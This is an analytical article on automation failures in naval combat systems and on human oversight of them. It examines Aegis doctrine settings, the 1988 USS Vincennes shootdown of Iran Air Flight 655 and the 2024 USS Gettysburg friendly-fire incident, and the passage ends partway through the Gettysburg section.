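# Automation Failures in Naval and Undersea Military Systems: The Evidence and What It Implies for Human Oversight

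## The automated systems and the sources of evidence

Naval automation is the use of machines at sea to do some or all of a task that a person would otherwise do, such as watching a radar screen, telling a submarine from a trawler by its sound, holding a course or firing at an incoming missile. Navies adopted it early because a crew often has more objects around it than people to watch them, and little time to act. Work (2021), in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, traces American naval automation back to May 1943, when the Mk-24 "Fido", an air-dropped torpedo that listened for German submarines and homed in on their noise, was first used in combat. In 1956 the Navy began developing a computer system to control the air defence of a whole task force. A warship finds, identifies and attacks targets with a combat system, which is a linked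 set of sensors, computers, displays and weapons. The cruiser USS Ticonderoga took the Aegis combat system to sea in 1983, as Watermolen (2025) recounts in *The shield of the fleet*, and Aegis remains the US Navy's main combat system.

Some of these machines have failed, in a few cases with heavy loss of life. Enough failures are on record to ask what kinds occur and whether the people supervising the machines catch them in time.

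### From detection to engagement

An attack at sea is the last in a chain of steps that military writers call the detect-to-engage sequence or the kill chain. Suppose an aircraft is approaching a destroyer fitted with Aegis. The first step is detection, when the ship's radar picks up an echo. The radar searches, tracks and guides missiles at the same time, and the US Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* fact sheet lists its capacity as more than 100 targets. Machine learning now does some of the filtering that separates real echoes from background noise, according to Watermolen.

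Computers then join successive echoes into a track, the system's record of one object, with its position, course, speed, altitude and a track number. They also merge detections from the ship's other sensors into the same file, and no step up to this point requires an operator to act.

The crew takes part in classification, which means establishing what the object is. In identification friend or foe (IFF), the ship sends a coded radio pulse and a transponder on the aircraft replies. Calfee (2003), in *Autonomous Agent-Based Simulation of an AEGIS Cruiser Combat Information Center*, lists the modes: civil and military aircraft share Mode 3 for air traffic control, Mode C reports altitude, and Mode 4 is an encrypted signal that identifies friendly military aircraft. Neither an airliner nor an enemy bomber sends a Mode 4 reply, so the lack of one does not show that an aircraft is hostile. In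 the combat information centre, where the crew monitors the combat system and decides whether to fire, the team considers the replies along with the aircraft's speed, altitude, course, radar emissions and point of origin. It then classifies the contact as friend, neutral, unknown, suspect or hostile.

The officers in charge then decide whether to radio a warning, send a fighter to look, wait, or prepare to shoot. If they choose to engage, the computers calculate when to launch the missile and where it will intercept the target, and then the missile launches.

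Other naval systems automate different parts of this chain. In a warship's sonar suite, computers process the sound from many underwater microphones, mark possible contacts and help to track them. Classification depends more on trained operators than it does in air defence, because a wreck, a whale and a submarine can look alike on sonar. The ship's command gives the order to fire a torpedo. A mine-hunting vehicle, often an autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV), steers itself along a planned route while its sonar records the seabed. Radio barely penetrates seawater, so nobody monitors the vehicle for much of its mission. Software may pick out mine-like shapes, but analysts commonly judge the images after the vehicle returns, and divers or a different vehicle deal with the mine. A drone boat, or uncrewed surface vessel (USV), uses automation mostly for steering, and it detects and tracks other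 vessels chiefly to avoid collisions. An operator ashore or on another ship sets its task and would normally authorise the use of any weapon it carries.

The CAPTOR mine, which the US Navy fielded in 1979, sat anchored in deep water with a torpedo inside. Its sonar ignored surface ships and listened for submarines, and when the mine recognised a hostile one, it released the torpedo with no further human involvement. According to Work, the risk of a mistaken attack was extremely low because no civilian craft operated at that depth and friendly submarines knew where the minefields lay. On that reasoning, the weapon's safety came from where the Navy placed it rather than from human supervision.

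### How a crew sets the automation

Crews adjust Aegis mostly by writing rules, as it has no single switch between "manual" and "automatic". *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a paper by a US Navy commander at the Naval War College, describes these rules, called "doctrine statements", as if-then conditions that operators enter at a console. An invented example is "if an air track is within 20 miles, is closing on the ship faster than 600 knots and gives no friendly IFF reply, label it hostile". Before a deployment, the crew obtains the characteristics of the threats it is likely to meet in the region and writes its rules to suit. It should rewrite them when the ship moves to another region.

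Calfee sorts the rules into five types. IFF doctrine sends the identification pulse automatically to any aircraft within chosen ranges and bearings. Identification doctrine assigns a class to tracks that fit a description, and crews typically use it to label airliners, which fly predictably. Drop-track doctrine deletes radar clutter before it reaches the screens. The remaining two, Auto-Standard Missile and Auto-Special, are weapons doctrines, under which the system may either prepare a missile so that a sailor has only to press the fire button or complete the engagement by itself.

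These settings correspond to the usual terms for human control. A human is "in the loop" when a person must approve each action. The crew either carries out the whole engagement by hand or fires a missile that the weapons doctrine has readied. A human is "on the loop" when the machine acts unless a person stops it, as when the weapons doctrine may fire at any track that meets its conditions while the crew watches. A keyed Fire Inhibit Switch can also physically disable the missile launchers, whatever the rules would allow.

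Work classes Aegis as a human-supervised, or on-the-loop, autonomous weapon. Montgomery reports that the US Navy customarily runs it in the loop, deliberately requiring human action before any launch. The accounts are compatible because Work describes what the system can do and Montgomery describes how crews use it. Together they show why the label should describe the setting in use rather than the ship. Other shipboard weapons also offer a choice of settings. The Phalanx gun, a last defence against missiles, has modes that range from manual aiming to complete automation. A Navy training text, *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*, also covers the Ship Self-Defense System, which can recommend an engagement to its operators or, in automatic mode, fire the weapons itself. The American military specification for combat-system manuals, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, requires the manuals to state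 the system's limits in manual, semiautomatic and automatic operation for anti-submarine and surface warfare as well as air defence.

"In the loop" usually describes only the last step, such as approving a launch. A captain who must approve every launch may still rely on a label that an identification rule attached, and nobody can assess a contact that a drop-track rule has removed from the screen. The crew exercised its judgment over those earlier steps when it wrote the rules, perhaps weeks before and with a different contact in mind. Montgomery found that operators distrusted the system partly because they did not understand how the doctrine statements interact, though she cites only one former combat systems officer by name for this. She still argues against making the system wait for a person's approval, because supersonic missiles leave so little time between detection and impact that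 the delay could lose the ship.

### What counts as an automation failure

In the naval cases, an automation failure is an event in which a machine's part in a task contributes to a harmful or dangerous result in one of three ways. The machine may malfunction, meaning that it fails to meet its specification. It may meet the specification but still mislead its crew. Or the crew may use it outside the conditions it was designed for.

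A ship's combat system might follow a friendly patrol aircraft returning to the ship as track 2207. If another aircraft crosses its path, the software could swap the two tracks' identities and label track 2207 "hostile". This would be a malfunction because it violates the specification.

Now suppose that the software works perfectly but the aircraft's transponder breaks. Under the specification, a track without a reply becomes "unknown, assumed hostile", and the display marks it with the same red symbol as a confirmed enemy. An officer glances at the symbol and mistakes track 2207 for a confirmed enemy, even though the software and display worked as their designers intended.

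A third version illustrates use outside design conditions. The display is also clear, but the ship has moved from the open ocean to a busy coast, where hills return radar echoes and dozens of aircraft are in the air. Its rules still classify anything that descends towards the ship without a transponder reply as a missile, so they misclassify Track 2207 when it descends to land with its transponder still silent.

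The three kinds of failure call for different remedies, which are a repair, a better display with training to match, or a limit on where and how the crew may use the system. Counting only malfunctions as failures would exclude the best-known case, the cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. In the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff judged that Aegis, the ship's combat system, "performed as designed". If a commander has a correct and clear picture and still makes a bad decision, that is a human error and not an automation failure.

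Real cases seldom fit a single type. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot, a land-based air-defence system that began development alongside Aegis, was involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In Montgomery's account of the official review, one cause was poor performance by the encrypted IFF mode, which looks like a malfunction. But the Army had also trained operators to trust an automatic mode meant for heavy missile attacks, whereas in the first 30 days they faced only nine ballistic-missile engagements, in airspace that carried some 41,000 friendly flights.

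### The evidence and its biases

The fullest accounts come from command investigations, in which a senior officer collects logs, recordings and testimony that outsiders can't get, and the chain of command comments on the findings. The public versions are redacted, and the Vincennes report omits even the identity of the officer whose censure the chairman wanted withdrawn. Investigators also have to consider who was culpable, which tends to draw attention to the person nearest the event, because only people can be negligent. In the Vincennes case, however, the chairman cleared the crew of culpable conduct and assigned the main responsibility to Iran. He also cleared the system, writing that the erosion of Aegis's advantages close to a land airfield was "not the fault of the system but geography". Under the definition above, that erosion could still count as an automation failure.

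Independent accident boards, such as the US National Transportation Safety Board, focus more on finding causes than on assigning blame, but they generally investigate a naval accident only when it involves a civilian vessel. The armed services run their own safety investigations and keep much of the testimony confidential so that witnesses will speak freely.

Operational tests are trials with ordinary crews in conditions close to real use. In the United States, a Pentagon office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, assesses them. The tests can catch a fault before it hurts anyone, and they record successes as well as failures. But live targets are expensive, so a test may include only a handful of firings. Much of the detail also stays inside the Navy. The public has no list of known defects and limitations, although Watermolen quotes the Aegis programme director at the Navy's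 Dahlgren laboratory as saying that testers tell the fleet about them so that crews can work around them.

Laboratory experiments let researchers repeat a task hundreds of times, vary one thing and publish everything, but the participants are often students, and none of them believes that a missile is coming. Press reports appear quickly and sometimes include details that officials left out, but they favour dramatic events and depend on whoever agreed to talk.

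Secrecy limits all of these sources. Montgomery notes that the rate at which the Aegis radar reports false contacts or misses real ones is classified. For the same reason, Calfee had to make up figures for his simulation of a cruiser's combat information centre. He gave the IFF system a 99 per cent chance of picking up a signal within 25 nautical miles and a 25 per cent chance beyond 250, and he used the same figures for the receiver that detects other vessels' and aircraft's radars. Such a model can illustrate how a team shares its work, but it cannot show how often the real equipment errs. Most of the public record is also American, and other navies' failures may differ in kind or frequency.

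The hardest gap in the evidence to fill is the number of uneventful uses. Investigations begin after something has gone wrong, and no navy publishes how many thousands of hours its crews spend with the same rules switched on and without incident. The cases can therefore show how a failure happens but not how likely it is.

The US Navy's latest accident statistics do not get round this problem. In October 2026 the Navy reported its highest totals of serious mishaps in at least ten years. Walsh (2026), in *Navy Class A Aviation Mishaps Reach Decade High*, gives 16 aviation mishaps and 11 afloat for the fiscal year that ended on 30 September. All were "Class A" mishaps, meaning that each involved a death, a permanent total disability, a destroyed aircraft or at least $2.5 million in damage. The afloat figure is about twice the average of 5.2 a year for fiscal 2015 to 2024 in the tables of the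 Naval Safety Command (2025), which keeps the count. However, there were already ten afloat mishaps in fiscal 2024.

Little in these totals concerns automation. Two of the 16 aviation mishaps involved uncrewed aircraft, and the published summaries do not indicate whether software played any part. The Navy has not attributed the rise in aviation mishaps to any single cause. For the ships, *美国海军2026财年发生27起A级航空和水面事故，创至少十年来新高* (2026), a summary by the Chinese news site 观察者网, lists two marines lost from amphibious ships, a collision between a destroyer and a supply ship during replenishment, and fires aboard an aircraft carrier and a destroyer. *US Navy reports highest number of Class A aviation, afloat mishaps* (Ceder, 2026) relies on the same Safety Command data, so the news reports amount to one source. The command's own charts, in the edition that runs to late August (Naval Safety Command,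 2026), sort mishaps by platform and give annual rates per 100 submarines or support ships. Calculating a rate for automation would require knowing how many hours a given system ran.

The counting rules also make the record harder to interpret. Task & Purpose's *Navy and Marine aviation accidents doubled amid Red Sea fight*, which covers the fiscal 2025 figures, reports that the Navy counted a fighter lost to friendly fire from the cruiser USS Gettysburg in December 2024 as an aviation mishap. The Navy did not count another fighter that went overboard while its carrier was dodging a missile, because enemy action had caused the loss. An undersea vehicle worth less than $2.5 million can be lost on a mission without being counted as a Class A mishap.

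## When a crew misreads correct data: the USS Vincennes

The cruiser USS Vincennes tracked Iran Air Flight 655 correctly on radar from take-off on 3 July 1988, and the ship's computers recorded a steady climb and a civilian transponder code. The captain nevertheless shot the airliner down, believing it was a fighter diving at his ship.

A crew misreads correct data when the sensors and software hold an accurate record but the decision-makers form a false belief from it. The mistake can happen when an operator selects a contact, reads a display, passes the reading on by voice or interprets it. This differs from a sensor or software error, where the record itself is false, and from a plain human error, where the crew understands the situation but still errs. Investigators can tell these apart by comparing the recorded data with what the decision-maker believed at the time. If only the belief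 was wrong, they have to ask whether the machine's design contributed to it. On the Vincennes, the design contributed in at least two ways, and the Navy's own investigator asked for changes to both.

### The seven minutes

In 1988 American warships were escorting tankers through the Persian Gulf during the war between Iran and Iraq. After an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark in 1987, Washington told captains they did not have to wait for an attacker to shoot first. Intelligence reports warned of an Iranian attack over the 4 July weekend, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners also used. The Vincennes and the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery were fighting Iranian gunboats when Flight 655 left Bandar Abbas for Dubai, 27 minutes late. A sailor checked the airline schedule and found no match. The Navy historian Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*,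 attributes this partly to the delay, a time-zone difference and the darkness of the combat information centre.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the US Department of Defense investigation, and his team reconstructed the engagement from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony. The ranges and altitudes below come from the tapes, and the times are Iranian local time.

| Time | Range (nautical miles) | Recorded altitude (feet) | In the combat information centre |
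|---|---|---|---|
| 10:18 | 44 | 2,500 | The crew is treating the track as "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 10:20 | 34 | 6,160 | An operator reports a military transponder reply, and others repeat "F-14" |
| 10:21 | 29 | 7,000 | The captain's air-defence adviser tells headquarters that the ship intends to fire at 20 miles; another officer calls out that it may be an airliner |
| 10:22 | 20 | 10,000 | The captain holds fire, and the crew points a fire-control radar at the aircraft |
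| 10:23 | 16 | 11,230 | Late in this minute, reports of a descent reach the captain |
| 10:24 | 10 | 12,950 | The first missile leaves the launcher and hits the airliner at 8 miles and 13,500 feet |

Captain Will Rogers first heard that the aircraft might be a threat about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire. He spent most of that time on the gunboats, which he considered the more urgent danger. A shell had jammed in the forward gun, so the ship turned hard at 30 knots to aim the other gun, and books and loose equipment fell from the consoles.

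The cruiser radioed repeated warnings on the military and civil distress frequencies. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably not listening to the civil frequency because he was climbing out and talking to air traffic control. Most warnings addressed an unidentified aircraft by its course and speed, and some addressed an Iranian fighter. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes case study*, the Navy later reported that the pilot could have thought every warning but one was meant for another aircraft. The frigate USS Sides sent that one about 40 seconds before the launch and included the airliner's transponder code.

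### How the airliner became a diving F-14

The F-14 label came from a single reply in Mode 2, a military mode of the IFF system. The airliner's transponder sent only the civilian Mode 3 code 6760 throughout the flight, and Airbus had never delivered an aircraft with Mode 2 equipment.

The sailor supervising identification was querying aircraft through a separate unit, the remote control indicator. When he selected a contact, the unit picked up replies from a small area around it, called the range gate. The gate did not follow the contact, so he had to move it by hand. According to the US Department of Defense report, he selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds without moving the gate, which stayed over the airfield as the airliner flew towards the ship. A layer of air near the sea was also carrying radio signals unusually far that day, an effect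 known as ducting. Fogarty concluded that the reply the sailor received could have come from a military aircraft on the ground. It carried the code 1100, which American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s.

The combat system never attached this reply to the airliner's track. The track's file held only the civilian code, and when another operator queried the aircraft again, he received only a Mode 3 reply. But the supervisor had already announced a possible F-14 over the internal voice circuit, and a sailor had typed "F-14" beside the track on the large screen in front of the captain.

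The false descent is harder to explain. The large screens could show a track's position, course and speed but not its real-time altitude, which appeared as a number on a small readout at each console. To find out whether an aircraft was climbing, an operator had to read the number, remember it and read it again. The reports that reached the captain were correct until the airliner was about 15 miles away. Then the tactical information coordinator, who passed air reports over the voice circuit, began to report that it was descending, although his own readout would have shown it climbing.

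Fogarty suggested that the coordinator might have read out ranges that his listeners mistook for altitudes, or confused the two himself. Several crew members remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet. The airliner passed through that altitude only as it fell, 33 seconds after the first missile hit. Fogarty used this to explain the recollection of one air controller, who had apparently remembered a later reading as an earlier one.

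Because the testimony differed so much from the tapes, Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist for help. They suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person becomes convinced that a particular event is happening and unconsciously distorts or rejects information that does not fit it. On this account, the Mode 2 report convinced the coordinator that an F-14 was attacking, and he then perceived the dive that an attack would involve. He also considered the officer in charge of the ship's air-defence team weak and inexperienced, so he pressed his warnings in every gap on the circuit and was reportedly yelling by the end.

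Fogarty wrote that stress, fixation on a task and unconscious distortion "may have played a major role". His caution was justified, because the specialists reached Bahrain after the formal hearing had closed, and a man who simply swapped two numbers under pressure would have left much the same evidence.

Scenario fulfilment also does not explain why nobody corrected him. Rogers had moved his best air-defence officer to the seat beside him as an adviser, but had also made him responsible for radio reports to headquarters. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, found that a quick look at the readout in front of the adviser would have shown that the aircraft was climbing. The adviser passed the report of a dive to Rogers without checking it, and later testified that he had "no reason to doubt" the men who gave it to him.

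### The change of track number

Rogers explained the reports of a descent differently, and *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992), a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, examined his explanation. Each ship on a shared data link numbers its contacts from its own block of four-digit track numbers. The Vincennes first numbered the airliner 4474. The Sides, which was tracking the same aircraft, dropped out of the link and reported it as 4131 after rejoining. The Aegis computers matched both numbers to one aircraft and, without alerting the operators, kept 4131 and released 4474 for reuse.

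In Rogers's account, the destroyer USS Spruance then happened to give the number 4474 to an American A-6 attack aircraft that was descending over the Gulf of Oman. HMS Manchester passed that track into the Vincennes's system. When the airliner was about 20 miles away, Rogers asked what 4474 was doing. Someone typed the number on a keypad instead of selecting the symbol on the screen, and read out the A-6's movements.

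The tapes support part of this. At 10:22 an operator selected track 4474 for five seconds, which the system was tracking at a range of 110 miles, an altitude of 11,900 feet and a speed of 448 knots. Two of the crew later remembered the supposed fighter flying at 445 and 450 knots, although the airliner never exceeded 385. This is the best evidence for the theory, because scenario fulfilment does not obviously explain why they remembered those speeds.

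Dotterway's statistics are less convincing. She compared 18 altitudes that witnesses remembered with those on the tapes. To isolate the apparent second aircraft, she removed the memories that seemed out of place and those that roughly matched the airliner's true path. The remaining altitudes fell steadily over time, with a correlation of −0.84. But removing most of the altitudes that showed a climb made the rest likely to show a descent, whether or not an A-6 was involved.

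According to the U.S. Naval Institute study, a mix-up at 20 miles could not have prompted Rogers to fire, because he had announced his intention to do so before the aircraft reached that distance. This rules out the mix-up as a cause of the announcement, but he then let the aircraft come closer and made his final decision more than a minute later.

The timing on the tapes is a more serious difficulty. The system dropped track 4474 about 40 seconds after the recorded selection, by about 10:23:45 at the latest, and the coordinator's reports of a descent reached Rogers only after that. A reading from the A-6 could have first suggested a dive, but the coordinator's later reports, repeated at almost every mile, cannot have come from that track. The console readout also gave range and bearing, so whoever read out the A-6's altitude would have had to overlook that it was 110 miles away in a different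 direction. The tapes don't show what happened at the command consoles, because the system kept no usable record of what Rogers and his adviser had selected.

Cox presents the mix-up as fact and writes that the answer Rogers received was correct but described the wrong aircraft. The US Department of Defense report concluded that no track crossover had occurred, because no second aircraft had carried the number 4131. That reason does not address Rogers's theory, which concerns 4474, the abandoned number. *The Vicennes incident*, a later Naval Postgraduate School article that reexamined the same unclassified data, goes only as far as the evidence allows and calls the mix-up "one possible explanation".

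### The frigate that saw a climb

The Sides was about 18 miles from the Vincennes and received its tracks over the data link, including the F-14 label. The captain of the Sides, Commander David Carlson, also had his own radar. He told the U.S. Naval Institute that he saw a slow, climbing aircraft that was giving off no radar signals. When his crew pointed a fire-control radar at it, which usually made Iranian military aircraft turn back, it flew straight on. He judged that it was not a threat.

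Then Carlson heard Rogers announce that he would shoot. Carlson went through the evidence again and wondered whether he himself was wrong, since Rogers had an Aegis cruiser and an intelligence team aboard. He remembered thinking, "He must know something I don't know," and he didn't call the Vincennes.

Carlson said he had judged a supposed F-14 to be harmless, and learned only after the missile launch that his own specialists had recognised a civilian code. Cox goes further, writing that Carlson had taken the aircraft for an airliner. Carlson also testified to Fogarty that the aircraft would not pass close to the Sides, a reassurance that did not apply to the Vincennes. Two of his crew remembered identifying it as a flight for Muslim pilgrims about three minutes before the launch. They said they had told the officer running the Sides's combat information centre, who did not remember hearing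 it.

Rear Admiral Anthony Less, the task force commander in Bahrain, had no usable live data link, so he could not check what the Vincennes's crew told him. He agreed to the engagement partly because he trusted Rogers and Aegis, but on condition that the crew warn the aircraft first.

### Whether the errors decided the outcome

In his endorsement of the US Department of Defense report, Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, accepted that the crew had made mistakes but denied that they were critical. Without the F-14 label, he argued, the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile" and the crew would have treated it the same way. The missing Mode 2 reply proved little, because Iranian fighters had threatened American ships in April without sending any IFF signal. The first report of a descent came only 20 to 30 seconds before the decision to fire,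 and even a climbing aircraft could have attacked at that range. Rogers still faced an aircraft that had come from a military airfield, was heading straight for him during a battle and was not answering.

Others in the chain of command were less sure. Crist thought that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the combat system's own information, and he listed altitude among the most useful signs that an aircraft is not hostile. When Rogers's adviser asked to fire at 20 miles, Rogers waited because nobody had detected the radar signals that a fighter would be likely to emit. His delay suggests that he was still weighing the evidence and that a report of a descent could have influenced him.

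Crowe's method also hides a connection between the errors. If scenario fulfilment is the right account, the false F-14 label led the coordinator to see a dive that did not happen. In that case, the label mattered a good deal, even if Rogers would have been just as wary of an unidentified aircraft.

The strongest critics of the official view place the decisive error earlier and say Rogers himself caused his lack of time. The U.S. Naval Institute study notes that he had sailed at top speed towards the gunboats for about 30 minutes and crossed into Iranian waters. Crowe later testified that the boats turned towards Rogers a minute after Rogers had received permission to fire. The public version of Fogarty's report omitted the crossing. Crowe at first told reporters that the ship was in international waters, and Cox confirms that he later admitted this was wrong. Carlson had already criticised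 the cruiser in print in 1989. The Los Angeles Times' *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes* reported him as saying that its behaviour had earned it the nickname "Robo Cruiser".

This criticism doesn't rule out a failure of design. Rogers's pursuit of the boats helps explain why he had so little time and attention to spare, and the displays and the IFF unit help explain what went wrong in that time.

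Whether automatic engagement would have spared the airliner depends on the rule the crew had entered, and the public report leaves out the rules that were in force. The system had recorded the aircraft as climbing and using a civilian code, so it would not have fired under a rule that required a descent or a military reply. Under a rule against any unidentified aircraft that came within 20 miles, it would have fired more than a minute before Rogers did. Crowe also pointed out that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type. Fogarty's remark about relying on the system's information therefore supports getting that information to the captain, but gives little support to removing him from the decision.

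Displaying the altitude trend is the change most likely to have helped. An arrow beside the track on the large screen would have shown everyone that the coordinator was wrong, including the officer who had stood up to say the aircraft might be an airliner. But the arrow would have helped only if someone was watching the screen it was on. Rogers had his own display set to the gunboats, and his adviser did not look at the number already in front of him. Rogers might also have fired anyway, for the reasons Crowe gave.

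A call from the Sides would have given Rogers a reading from a separate radar. A vague doubt would probably not have been enough, since when one of his own officers suggested the aircraft was an airliner, he raised a hand in acknowledgment and carried on. A firm report that the aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian code would have challenged both of the crew's errors. Carlson needed his specialists' information to make that report, and he told the U.S. Naval Institute that he might have called Rogers if they had come forward.

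### What the Navy changed

Crowe wrote in his endorsement that Aegis had performed as designed, but he also asked for "additional human engineering" on its displays. He wanted the vital information on the large screen so that the captain and his assistants would not have to keep shifting their attention between displays. He also wanted the Navy to consider marking contacts as ascending or descending. Fogarty observed that the Navy's tools for telling friend from foe had been built mainly for the open ocean, where a crew has more time and fewer airliners to identify.

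Fogarty recommended that the Navy reconsider the design of the large screen to show altitude, and look into making the range gate follow the selected track. He also suggested exercises in which some target drones imitate airliners and fly close to simulated attackers. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci announced psychological testing for Aegis operators and changes to the displays at the briefing covered in the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

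The shootdown also changed what the Navy studied. *Naturalistic Decision Making* (Klein, 2008) traces the Navy's interest in that field to the Vincennes. The field examines how experienced people make decisions in real settings, with little time and uncertain information. The Navy set up a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes one of the programme's results.

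Earlier tests in the programme had put experienced officers through simulated coastal missions with the Navy's existing displays. The officers confused track numbers such as 7003 and 7033 and remembered climbing aircraft as descending. Some also held on to their first judgement of a threat whatever they learned later. Investigators and critics have proposed similar errors in the Vincennes case. The officers in the tests made them without being under fire, which weakens any explanation based on combat stress alone. Dotterway had already argued against such an explanation from the case itself.

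The researchers built a prototype display to reduce how much officers had to remember. It plots a contact's altitude and range over time, so officers can easily see a climb. A separate panel lists the evidence for and against the current assessment and the assumptions behind it. Eight teams of experienced officers each ran two scenarios with the prototype and two with their usual displays alone. With the prototype, they identified significantly more of the critical contacts in the early and middle parts of a scenario and were more likely to take defensive action in time. They also spent less time asking one another for basic data. The number of contacts they warned or illuminated with radar did not change.

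The experiment did not show that the prototype would prevent an attack on an airliner. Morrison and colleagues measured how well teams recognised and responded to threats, but did not report how often a team fired on a neutral aircraft. The officers thought the panel of evidence would help prevent such attacks, but they had spent only a few hours with it in a simulator. The researchers also lacked the resources to test each part of the display separately, so the benefit of showing altitude trend remains unmeasured. A later version of the prototype has an arrow that shows whether a contact is climbing or descending. In 1996, eight years after Crowe had suggested something similar, officers using conventional systems still had to work that out themselves.

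## When the system shows a false picture: the USS Gettysburg

Early on 22 December 2024, local time, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at American F/A-18 fighters returning to their aircraft carrier in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed its target and the other narrowly missed. The crew thought they were shooting at anti-ship missiles. The ship's combat system, which should have labelled the jets as friendly, showed them as "unknown".

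A system shows a false picture when faulty or missing inputs make the shared display wrong and the crew does not know it. The captain then believes the same error that the display shows. This differs from the Vincennes, where the computers had the right data about Iran Air Flight 655 but the captain believed something else. A better screen would not correct a false picture, because the inputs would still be faulty or missing.

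The crew's ignorance of the fault matters as much as the fault itself, especially with identification friend or foe (IFF). A lost reply looks the same to the ship as a reply that was never sent. Suppose, using invented figures, that a working system gets a reply from 99 of every 100 friendly jets and never from a missile. Silence then cuts the odds that a contact is friendly to a hundredth of what they were. If a fault is losing half the replies, silence only roughly halves those odds. A crew that has not heard about the fault will go on treating silence as strong evidence that a contact is not friendly, when it has become weak evidence.

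### The night of the shooting

The carrier USS Harry S. Truman and its escorts had entered the Red Sea a week earlier to fight the Houthis, the Yemeni movement attacking merchant ships. The Gettysburg commanded the group's air defences. On 21 December the group launched its first attack on Houthi targets in Yemen, and the Houthis answered with drones and anti-ship missiles sooner than the cruiser's crew expected. The group shot down two cruise missiles and two attack drones, according to a US official quoted in The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*, and the crew had good reason to expect more.

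The Gettysburg's crew had a poor idea of where their own aircraft were. The ship took no part in planning the strike. *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (The Aviationist, 2025) quotes the Navy's investigation, which found that members of the combat information centre team did not understand when the strike would happen or how the aircraft would return. During the night, commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships. This surprised the cruiser's captain, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors with concerns. Air Force Times reports that by the time the last jets approached the carrier, people on the Gettysburg believed every friendly aircraft had already landed. Anything still flying towards the ships would look to them like an attack.

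The first target was an F/A-18F that had been refuelling other aircraft. Its two crew members saw the cruiser launch a missile and assumed it was meant for a drone. When the missile turned towards them, they ejected before it hit. Rescuers recovered both. A second jet, which had taken fuel from the first shortly before, was about a minute behind. Its crew saw the explosion and then another missile heading towards them. The pilot lit the afterburners and kept a hand on the ejection handle, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind, as The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* recounts. The cruiser also tracked a third Super Hornet as a target but did not fire at it.

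### How the safeguards failed

The Navy released its 152-page investigation in December 2025 with heavy redactions, so the public knows it mainly through the unredacted passages and what officers told reporters. An earlier, unofficial account helps fill the gaps. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who had commanded three Aegis cruisers, wrote Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* about two months after the shooting, using unnamed sources. The investigation later confirmed his main points about the IFF system and the data link, but some of his other details have no public confirmation.

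IFF was the most important safeguard to fail. Friendly military aircraft identify themselves with an encrypted signal called Mode 5. Watchstanders told the investigators that the Gettysburg's IFF often failed, and in several ways. Old replies stayed on the display, Mode 5 replies did not appear, and the system did not match replies with the tracks from the Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), a network through which ships pool their radar data. All these faults were intermittent. Such faults can be harder to notice than a complete failure, because a system that still identifies some aircraft can appear to be working properly.

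According to Eyer, the missile system automatically sends a Mode 5 query before any launch and will not fire at a target that returns a friendly reply. If he is right, the last automatic check before launch depended on the same replies as the label on the screen, so a fault that hid a friendly jet from the crew could also have disabled the check meant to protect it. He adds that CEC, which could have identified the jet independently, was not working that night and that the ship had not reported the breakdown.

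Link 16, a military data link, offered another way to recognise the jets, because each aircraft on it automatically broadcasts its position and identity. The link had been degraded for weeks, and on the evening of the shooting it failed from about 6 p.m. to just after 9 p.m. Greenwich time. Air Force Times puts the two launches at 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. Greenwich time, when it was already the next day in the Red Sea, so the outage had ended before the cruiser fired. But investigators also listed a problem with the position broadcasts among the ship's deficiencies, so the restored link may still not have shown the jets correctly on the display.

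Radar could not make up for the loss. A cruiser shuts down much of its radar when a helicopter lands, to avoid harming the helicopter, and the Gettysburg's helicopter was landing as the jets returned. The ship restored full coverage only shortly before it fired. In Eyer's account, one operator had received a friendly reply from the jet before the radar coverage shrank. When the crew detected the jet again, they labelled it a "Vampire", the code word for an incoming missile. An E-2D Hawkeye, an aircraft with a large search radar, was overhead and might have covered the gap, but its radar had problems too.

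The watch in the combat information centre also changed while the jets were on their way back. Many people aboard knew that the IFF system was generally unreliable, but The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new operators did not know it was malfunctioning at the time. This made the fault much more dangerous, because these operators had to interpret a missing reply. The investigators described an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working.

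### Five minutes without an order

The strike group's admiral and his staff were supposed to be another safeguard. Eyer explains that they supervised the cruiser through "command by negation", under which a subordinate commander acts on his own authority unless a superior stops him. A human on the loop has the same role, but supervises a machine instead of a ship's crew.

At 11:25 the group's military lawyer noticed friendly markings on what others had identified as a missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes, the battle watch captain, who was monitoring events for the admiral, did not order the cruiser to cease fire or break off the engagement. The War Zone reports that calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored, which suggests other people tried to stop the shooting without a formal order.

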